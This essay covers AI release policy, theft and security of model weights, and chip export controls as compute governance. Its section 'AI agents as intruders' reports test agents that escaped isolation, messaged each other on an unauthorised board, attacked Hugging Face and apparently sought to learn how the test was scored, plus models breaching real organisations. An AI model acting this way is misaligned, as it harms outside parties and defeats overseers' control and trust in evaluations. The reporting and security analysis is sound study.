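If the developer withholds the model, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of *λ*<sub>S</sub> per year and defenders at a rate of *λ*<sub>D</sub>. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−*λt*), which is also how much access publication would add for that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking the capability and defenders a 50% chance, so withholding the model has reduced defenders' access more than adversaries'.

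This happens whenever *λ*<sub>S</sub> is larger than *λ*<sub>D</sub>, but that doesn't mean the developer should publish. Adversaries might be able to do far more with the model than defenders can. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability, so nearly all their access would come from publication. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, publication increases adversaries' access more. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 82 percentage points of access for adversaries after a year and 22 for defenders.

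Commey also puts numbers on a head start for defenders. If they install their protection at a rate of *μ* per year and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is:

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*<sub>S</sub>)*τ*))

With Commey's illustrative *μ* of 2.5, defenders need about five months on average. They succeed half the time with a four-month head start and 70% of the time with a one-year head start. Even with an unlimited head start, they succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes succeed first. If defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (*λ*<sub>S</sub> = 4), a one-year head start gives defenders an 11% chance.

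Withholding a model permanently is therefore most useful when opportunists would do serious harm with it and sophisticated adversaries have few other ways to get the capability. It is less useful when many independent defenders would each protect something that a central team would miss. Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44%, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publishing with few restrictions in 7%.

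These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they aren't the chances that each policy is right. The share for permanent control rose to 32% when Commey widened the range and fell to 8% when he narrowed it. The inputs are guesses, because nobody has measured how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes.

The model also assumes that a developer sticks to its announced policy, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. The last assumption is a poor fit for 2026, because when Moonshot publishes a model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. They may still differ in hardware and skill, but the gap between their waiting times should be smaller than Commey's model implies. Commey acknowledges leaving out such common shocks.

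### The case for openness

Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves, which also kept the records inside the company. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models.

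Outside scrutiny is another benefit. Bostrom noted that developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Independent researchers might correct this bias, but they don't always need public weights to do so. OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to GPT-2's larger versions while still withholding them from everyone else.

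Some researchers have also argued that defenders need a powerful text generator to recognise its output. OpenAI's results were less favourable to this argument. Its best detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, although it was built from a different kind of model that can't generate text well.

Secrecy may also concentrate power. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably feared this, and that the AI safety community was divided over openness. Elon Musk gave this fear as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he doubted that a world with many AIs would be safe, since systems built from the same published code may share the same flaw. And if attack turns out to be much easier than defence, every additional independent actor makes a disaster more likely.

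All these benefits count towards the true value of a release, which is an input to the formula for the curse. If they outweigh the harms, the curse hardly matters, because at least one of several developers will almost certainly publish. People who disagree about open weights mostly disagree about that value, so their disagreement can't be resolved by appealing to the curse.

### What the curse can guide

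The curse is a better argument for joint rules than for private caution. A rule has to cover every developer with about the same capabilities, because a single exempt developer could still go ahead with a release. It shouldn't require everyone's consent to each release, or the most pessimistic developer would block useful ones. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that researchers can decide separately what to publish, when, and to whom, so a rule can delay publication or limit who receives the work without banning publication. Computer security researchers have long worked this way, usually telling the software's maker about a flaw first and publishing once a fix is available.

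Review before release is the other sensible use. A company can review its own models, as OpenAI did before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its staff share many of its beliefs and depend on its revenue. Outside reviewers can reduce both problems if they come from different fields and don't profit from the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya also suggest assessing some research before it begins, as medical ethics boards do, though they concede this is difficult when the research aims at a general ability with thousands of uses. Commey adds that reviewers should reopen a decision when a foreign competitor publishes comparable weights, or when defenders fail to deliver the protection they promised.

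The original paper's advice to individuals transfers less well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas told people to treat the inaction of others as evidence against acting. But if a company's rivals withhold their weights to protect their subscriptions, or publish them to gain users, their choice is little evidence of whether release is dangerous. A developer must work out why the others acted as they did before it can learn from their choices, and their public explanations are not a reliable guide.

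## Information security: early warnings and later events

A company that withholds a model's weights controls who can use the model only until somebody steals a copy. Most of the advice about racing and release depends on that control, but a young company may not be able to keep it if professional spies target the weights. The most detailed warnings about this problem came out after 2018, although early macrostrategists often get credit for seeing it.

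### When the warnings appeared

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explicitly warned that a powerful state might try to acquire another country's AI project through espionage, theft, bribery or even military conquest. He mentioned this only briefly, while discussing how governments would react once they understood the stakes, and did not go into how developers could protect themselves.

Two publications from 2018 touched on information security. Brundage and colleagues expected well-resourced attackers to obtain AI code by spying. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe reasoned that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, AI leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. He also listed "insecure compute" among the factors that might affect a race. But that passage was mainly about researchers who publish their work, and he left most of the subject as questions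 for others to study.

The warning people usually cite is from June 2019, just after the early period. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, predicted that states and others would attack leading AI projects to steal their technology, with growing skill and resources. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) They thought theft might allow a malicious or careless group to be the first to use very advanced AI, and the threat of theft might make a race more frantic, leaving too little time for safety research and testing.

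Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that this was a common view among people who had studied AI strategy for several years. The concern predated their post, as Open Philanthropy had been looking unsuccessfully for a full-time security expert since February 2018. But a job search isn't a published claim. By the end of 2018, early researchers had warned in print that states might steal AI, and Bostrom had separately argued that a leader with a small lead can't be careful without risking that lead. The 2019 post combined the two points.

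In May 2022 Ladish and Heim published a longer treatment, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim on AI governance. They presented their post as a follow-up to the 2019 one, and it mostly added detail about why information security is so hard. The paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, each of whom presumably had a laptop and some access to the model. The Linux kernel, just one component of the software such models run on, has more than 20 million lines of code, and a flaw in any of them might let an attacker in. People are usually easier to exploit than code. In 2020 hackers, probably including teenagers, took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates after manipulating a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials.

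Ladish and Heim also pointed out that states will act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. A government that mistakes a model for a strategic weapon will still try to steal it. Ladish and Heim expected spies to also target chip suppliers and even AI governance researchers.

### What a thief gains

Theft is attractive because training a model costs a great deal and running a copy costs very little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with the weights also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work this out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's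 restrictions or monitoring.

In 2014 it wasn't obvious that thieves would target an AI's weights. If programmers had written a seed AI by hand, as Yudkowsky once expected, thieves would have wanted its source code, which might have fit on a memory stick. The general argument still applies to trained models because both kinds of AI are easy to copy. Trained models are a little easier to protect because their weights take up terabytes.

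Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its rivals and wants to spend that year on safety, but each month there is a 5% chance somebody steals its model. The chance that the lead survives all twelve months is 0.95^12, or 54%. On average, the developer gets fewer than nine of the twelve months. To have a 90% chance of keeping its lead for the whole year, it would need to cut the monthly risk to about 0.9%.

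Five independent groups with a 1% chance each would pose almost the same risk of theft as one very capable spy with a 5% chance. In this respect theft resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the developer fails if any one group succeeds.

The risk of theft can do harm even if nothing is stolen. In a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that a project's leaders will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if they are confident nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. A developer that thinks it has only a 54% chance of keeping its lead may decide to use that lead immediately.

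The example exaggerates by treating a single theft as the end of the lead. Stealing the weights gives a thief one model, but not the staff, chips and unpublished methods that produced it, and the developer may release a better one within months. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so stealing a released model would have gained most thieves a few months at most. A stolen model would be worth much more if the developer had kept it secret for a long time, or if it could do enough AI research to help the thief build the next one. The early writers were mainly worried about AI of that kind.

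### RAND's five levels

Advising a company to improve security is of little use unless the company knows whom it is trying to keep out. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Attackers had already used most of these methods against other targets. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees, getting a spy hired and seizing the building by force. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

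The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
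| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know about software flaws that nobody else has found. SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. SL4 is meant to stop operations that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop their best efforts, which they reserve for a handful of targets.

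Strength in one area of security doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security won't protect a model's weights if an employee takes a bribe or someone leaves a copy on a less protected machine.

Because model weights are so large, a defender can slow their theft by limiting the rate of outgoing data. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. The same connection could carry more than 150,000 words of text every second, but researchers who need to move whole models between machines would find the limit very frustrating. The experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some called it very useful and cheap, while others called it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

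They agreed about the lower security levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. There is no public record of what the best spies can do, and a company that has never caught one doesn't know whether its defences worked.

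In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies to reach. By May 2026 others had drafted a first set of detailed requirements for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but the draft doesn't show that anyone meets them.

### How secure developers say they are

Security became much more important to AI companies' safety claims in 2025. Until then, they had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, so theft of the weights would mostly have been a commercial problem. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Filters on a chatbot can't stop an extremist who has the weights, so the companies' case for safety now depended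 on preventing theft. Stein-Perlman doubted that their security was good enough, and some companies did not claim to be secure against hacker groups.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It said these were meant to stop most non-state attackers, but did not claim they could stop a government that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms. Google DeepMind's safety framework from the same year refers to RAND's levels directly, but as recommendations for models with particular dangerous capabilities, not as a claim that the company has reached them.

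In July 2026 RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, and outsiders can say little more than that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading American companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Anthropic had committed to third-party audits.

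Other dangerous industries have dealt with this problem through outside checks. A separate RAND study of how regulators enforce security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that the successful arrangements combine clear requirements with capable institutions, inspection and penalties. AI companies mostly set their own requirements and report on their own compliance. Customers and rivals therefore can't tell whether a company is at SL2 or SL3, which weakens its incentive to pay for the higher level.

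### What thieves have taken

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology. The *New York Times* reported this more than a year later, adding that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company had told its staff but not the public, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

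Linwei Ding's case is closer to what Bostrom described. Ding, an engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential documents while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Under American law, economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so. But the documents described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and no model weights were involved. Ding was also an employee rather than a hacker, which fits the view, widely shared among RAND's experts, that insiders are a significant danger.

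Model weights have leaked without espionage. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 through researchers it had been shared with, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked the following January. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group used the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. This is much less serious than taking a copy of the model. The public had learned about Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic intended because somebody had misconfigured the company's website management system.

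The early warnings mostly left out distillation, a way of copying a model through its outputs. A developer can ask a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The imitation can have much of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't easily check the accusation. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods and suggests limiting how much each account can ask, but that does little against someone with thousands of accounts. A company can't entirely prevent distillation without refusing to sell access to its model.

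There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a thief benefits from secrecy and a company may hide a theft to avoid embarrassment and trouble with its shareholders. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

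The general warning was right, since people did try to steal from AI developers and sometimes succeeded. It was also a fairly safe prediction. In the years before *Superintelligence* came out, Chinese hackers had stolen designs from American drone companies, and an attack disclosed in 2010 had compromised trade secrets at Google. Anyone who expected AI to be valuable should have expected spies to want it. The bolder claim was that a theft would wipe out a careful developer's lead, and with it the time to work on safety. Nothing on the public record shows that this has happened.

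### AI agents as intruders

In July 2026, OpenAI was responsible for one of the year's most serious break-ins, which its agents carried out during a test of how well its models could hack. The following month, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

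The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, in some cases as early as April.

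Researchers who gave early warnings about AI security focused on the theft of AI. They wrote little about a model breaking into someone else's computers during a test, although they had thought about escape for years. Dafoe's agenda listed "boxing", or confining an AI, among the topics for safety research. Brundage and colleagues expected automated hacking, but mainly by criminals and governments using AI as a tool. Work on escape was written for safety researchers and stayed separate from the work on security, which was written for security staff.

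In 2022, Ladish and Heim gave the example of a developer who worries that a model that writes code might be a security threat, but decides that running it in a standard software container is enough protection. They thought this developer had failed to think like an attacker. The example is a passing remark in a post about theft, but it describes the problem of 2026 better than most of the longer warnings.

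Some measures against thieves, such as isolated networks, close monitoring and limits on outgoing data, also help to contain AI agents. But most security systems rely on recognising who is allowed in, and an agent already has a legitimate account and permission to run programs. It is in much the same position as a dishonest employee, except that a company can start a thousand copies of it in an afternoon. Security staff have long planned for one or two traitors in a large organisation, but planning for several hundred that act together is new, and RAND's security levels were not designed for it.

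### What security costs

High security would change how AI companies work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five security levels from model weights to the methods used to build models. These methods are harder to protect because a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal them. The main remedy is to limit what each person learns to what their job requires. To protect against the most capable states, a company might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare. AI researchers are used to talking freely and changing employers often, and many might prefer to work for a less secure rival.

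Security measures protect a developer's lead, but they also use up some of it. Anthropic's work to protect its weights delayed a new model by more than a month. In the earlier example, the developer with a twelve-month lead and a 5% monthly risk of theft keeps less than nine months of that lead on average. If it spends two months on security before training the model and cuts the monthly risk to 1%, it keeps about nine and a half of the remaining ten months, so the delay is worthwhile. If the same improvement takes four months, it keeps only about seven and a half and would have done better to accept the risk. A company in a close race has less time to spend, so it may stay insecure even when its managers understand the danger.

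Secrecy can also hinder outside checks. Independent evaluators can learn much more about a model by examining its internal workings or testing a version without the usual safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the European Union's code of practice for AI asks developers to give qualified evaluators this access, and that it requires the evaluators to follow strict security rules in return. But each evaluator is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can cite this risk as a reason to keep evaluators out, and it will be partly right. Dividing up knowledge also weakens checks inside the company, because employees who see only their own part of a project are less likely to notice that the whole is dangerous.

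The conflict is smaller for weights than for methods. An evaluator needs to run experiments on a model but doesn't need a copy of its weights, and RAND recommends software that allows experiments while making copying difficult. Its experts wanted this mainly so that a company's own researchers could keep working, but it would serve outside evaluators equally well. However, an evaluator who has to understand how a company trained its model will leave with that knowledge.

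## Compute as a chokepoint: controlling AI through chips

Computing power can't be copied the way a model's weights or a training method can. A thief can copy weights in days, and an engineer who changes jobs can take a training method to a rival in her head. To get more computing power, a developer needs more or better chips, and very few companies can make the best ones.

People who credit early macrostrategy with foreseeing the importance of compute usually conflate the claim that more computing power makes AI more capable with the claim that governments can control who gets it. In 1998, researchers were already arguing about whether hardware drives AI progress, and by 2010 several of the best-known early writers suspected that ideas mattered more. The proposal to control the supply of computing power came later. A 2012 version was aimed at a kind of AI that nobody has built, and the modern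 version dates from 2018.

### Whether AI was waiting for hardware or ideas

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) agreed that weak hardware had held the field back. Bostrom wrote that computers in the 1970s had about as much computing power as an insect and achieved about an insect's level of intelligence.

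Bostrom also estimated the computing power of the human brain. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. Moravec had estimated 10^14 by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom calculated that if speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest machines would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

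The hardware arrived on time, at least by the lower estimate. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. Both estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second, within Bostrom's range. Yet developers run many thousands of these chips for months to train one large model.

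In 1998, Bostrom didn't suggest controlling the hardware supply. He mentioned that a chip factory could cost over $2 billion, but only to point out that progress might slow if funding levelled off. He also thought researchers might one day run huge brain simulations on computers scattered across the internet, and if AI had developed that way, there would be no chokepoint.

Opinion then moved towards software. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom thought it almost certain that human-level computing power would exist well before 2050, and treated software as harder to forecast. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked what would follow if ideas were the real limit. Summarising their case in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people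 in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable increase in machine intelligence. He argued that better software often brought bigger improvements than better hardware, so AI progress seemed to depend on rare insights that nobody could hurry.

Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and Muehlhauser (2012) declined to assume that hardware trends determine progress in software. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan for a seed AI had also rested on the view that software was the bottleneck.

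Shulman and Sandberg's argument has held up better than their suspicion about software. If ideas are the limit, they reasoned, hardware keeps improving until someone has the right idea, and the resulting "hardware overhang" lets that developer immediately run many fast copies of the AI. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for copies, so later progress will be more gradual. Developers in the 2020s spend as much as they can raise on chips, which looks much more like the hardware case. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing chip improvement as a precaution against a sudden breakthrough, but asked who would want to do that.

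### The first proposals to control the supply

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay dating from 2012 and expanded since, the pseudonymous American writer Gwern argued that states could slow the improvement of computers by regulating chip factories. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chip manufacturing. About 20 manufacturers had been able to make chips at an older level of precision, 130 nanometres, but only five could do so at 20 or 22. The factories were too large and used too much electricity to hide, and they all seemed to be in countries allied with the United States.

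Gwern thought economies of scale were too strong for regulation to push chip production into many small factories. Even if it did, small producers would have to charge far more for each chip, which would slow progress anyway. He also showed how little spare capacity the industry had. In December 2010, a voltage dip lasting less than a tenth of a second stopped one Toshiba factory, which cut the world's output of flash memory by 7.5% that quarter.

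This is close to the reasoning behind today's export controls, but Gwern was asking whether regulation could delay whole brain emulation, which would certainly need enormous computing power. He thought AI written from scratch might need much less, so slowing chip development would make such AI more likely to arrive first. Someone in 2012 who followed the essay's logic to prevent dangerous AI of that kind would not have interfered with chip factories.

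The modern argument took shape in the spring of 2018. That March, Hwang (2018), who was at the MIT Media Lab rather than FHI, published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that most writing about AI treated computing power as a background condition. He traced where the hardware came from and who made it, and concluded that it was "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software or data. He expected export controls to play a significant role.

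Two months later, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez measured how much computing power the largest training runs used. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the figure had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and about every two years before then. Their main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covered a 300,000-fold increase. Amodei and Hernandez called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithms, but they used it only to measure progress. They recommended more funding for academic research and did not propose controlling the supply of compute.

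"AI and Compute" qualified its chart by noting that some important results had needed very little computing power. It estimated that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one nine-hundredth of what one large translation system had used. Inventing the transformer took little computing power, but getting the most out of it later cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That pattern reconciles the two early positions better than either side did at the time.

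Carey soon replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that growth this fast would become unaffordable. The arithmetic supports him. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, and eight more years of tenfold annual growth would have multiplied their size by 100 million. Even with chips 30 times cheaper per operation, a $5 million cluster would have become a $17 trillion one. The claim that compute matters has held up very well, but the 2018 trend line did not predict 2026.

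### Where the supply narrows

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Chip factories, called fabs, use them along with hundreds of other tools. The leading fab company is Taiwan's TSMC, which already had 59% of the contract chipmaking market in 2016, according to Hwang.

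Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI but owns no chip factories, so it pays TSMC to make them. In late 2017 Nvidia had about 73% of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip that turned out to suit neural networks. Cloud companies and AI developers then install the chips by the thousand in data centres and link them with fast connections so that they can work on one model together.

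Few companies are in this business because it is so expensive to enter. Bostrom's 1998 figure for the cost of a factory was $2 billion, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) puts it at $20 billion. A newcomer would also need EUV machines, experienced engineers and enough customers to keep the factory busy. A factory in Taiwan depends on American equipment and software, and American law can make their use conditional on where the chips go.

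The fullest statement of the policy argument came six years after Hwang's, from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- It is *detectable*, because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power.
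- It is *excludable*, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, while a published algorithm is available to everyone.
- It is *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and work out how many operations they perform.
- It comes from a *concentrated supply chain*, because a few firms dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

Governments can use these properties for more than keeping chips from rivals. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry of chips, rules that make cloud companies report large training runs, and hardware that would let several parties jointly approve a risky training run. A 2023 American executive order used quantifiability by requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

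The same properties make compute governance open to abuse. A government that can monitor and shut down large AI projects can also spy on them or reserve AI for its allies. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using controls only where acting after the harm would be too late. They disagreed about which measures were desirable.

### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

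In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. If BIS had restricted only the chips, China could have bought the equipment and made its own.

The first version of the US export controls restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data speed and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, so it was poor for training models but quite good for running them.

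Policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but said in July that it would allow them again. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers.

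Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the terms BIS adopted in January 2026. BIS would review each application individually instead of presuming denial. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them as they passed through the country. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

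The Chinese government then held up the chips, and by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, where officials wanted companies to use domestic processors. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

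A day earlier BIS had moved to close a much older gap. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. Under the new rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will give too much computing power to companies based in China, in 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, or in Macau. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

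The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

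### What Chinese developers could get

Chinese developers' own purchases and statements are the best evidence that the controls restrict them. They paid billions of dollars for the H200 when Nvidia was already selling better chips elsewhere, which would make little sense if they had enough good domestic ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but that the embargo on advanced chips was.

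DeepSeek is also the favourite example of people who think the controls failed. It reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The model was close enough to the best American ones to alarm investors. This shows that DeepSeek used its hardware very efficiently, but it is better evidence of a gap in the first rule than of a flaw in the idea of controlling AI through chips, since the company couldn't have legally bought those chips after October 2023.

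Renting abroad may have supplied far more computing power than licensed sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the next year. Licensed sales were $2.4 billion a quarter, or less than $10 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the new licences for five countries also affect customers with no connection to China. But it suggests that licensed sales, which officials argued about for much of 2026, were one of China's smaller sources of computing power.

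Kress said the rules would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, then while demand exceeds supply, controls cost the seller very little and mainly affect who gets the chips.

Smuggling is harder to assess, since successful smugglers leave few records. BIS justified its licences for the five countries by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and House Democrats have asked for records about a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore. This shows that officials worry about diversion, but not how many chips were smuggled.

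Huawei sells AI processors, but Chinese fabs have to make them without EUV machines, which makes advanced chips more expensive and harder to produce in quantity. Beijing's refusal of the H200 could equally mean that domestic chips are now good enough or that officials will accept worse AI for a few years in return for independence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, so Nvidia's decision may have changed little.

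### How the lever weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If a capability takes *C* FLOP to train today and algorithms become *r* times as efficient each year, training it will take *C*/*r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three years if *r* were 3, and about 5 × 10^23 if *r* were 6.

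This matters for any fixed limit on chips. The table shows roughly how long training would take on different numbers of H100s or H200s, assuming it uses a third of their theoretical speed, as Amodei and Hernandez usually did for graphics processors. The first row is the limit in the November 2026 rule. The second is roughly how many H200s several large Chinese internet companies had each received by then, and the third is the number held in Hong Kong.

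| Chips | 10^26 FLOP (today) | 4 × 10^24 FLOP (3× a year) | 5 × 10^23 FLOP (6× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 13 years | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 2 weeks | 2 days |
| 600,000 | 6 days | 5 hours | 40 minutes |

Nobody could use 600,000 chips this efficiently in practice, but the first row matters most. A limit that rules out a training run today may allow it within three years. BIS could lower the limit each year, but that would affect a growing number of ordinary businesses. The exemption for recommendation systems suggests that BIS already had to consider this problem.

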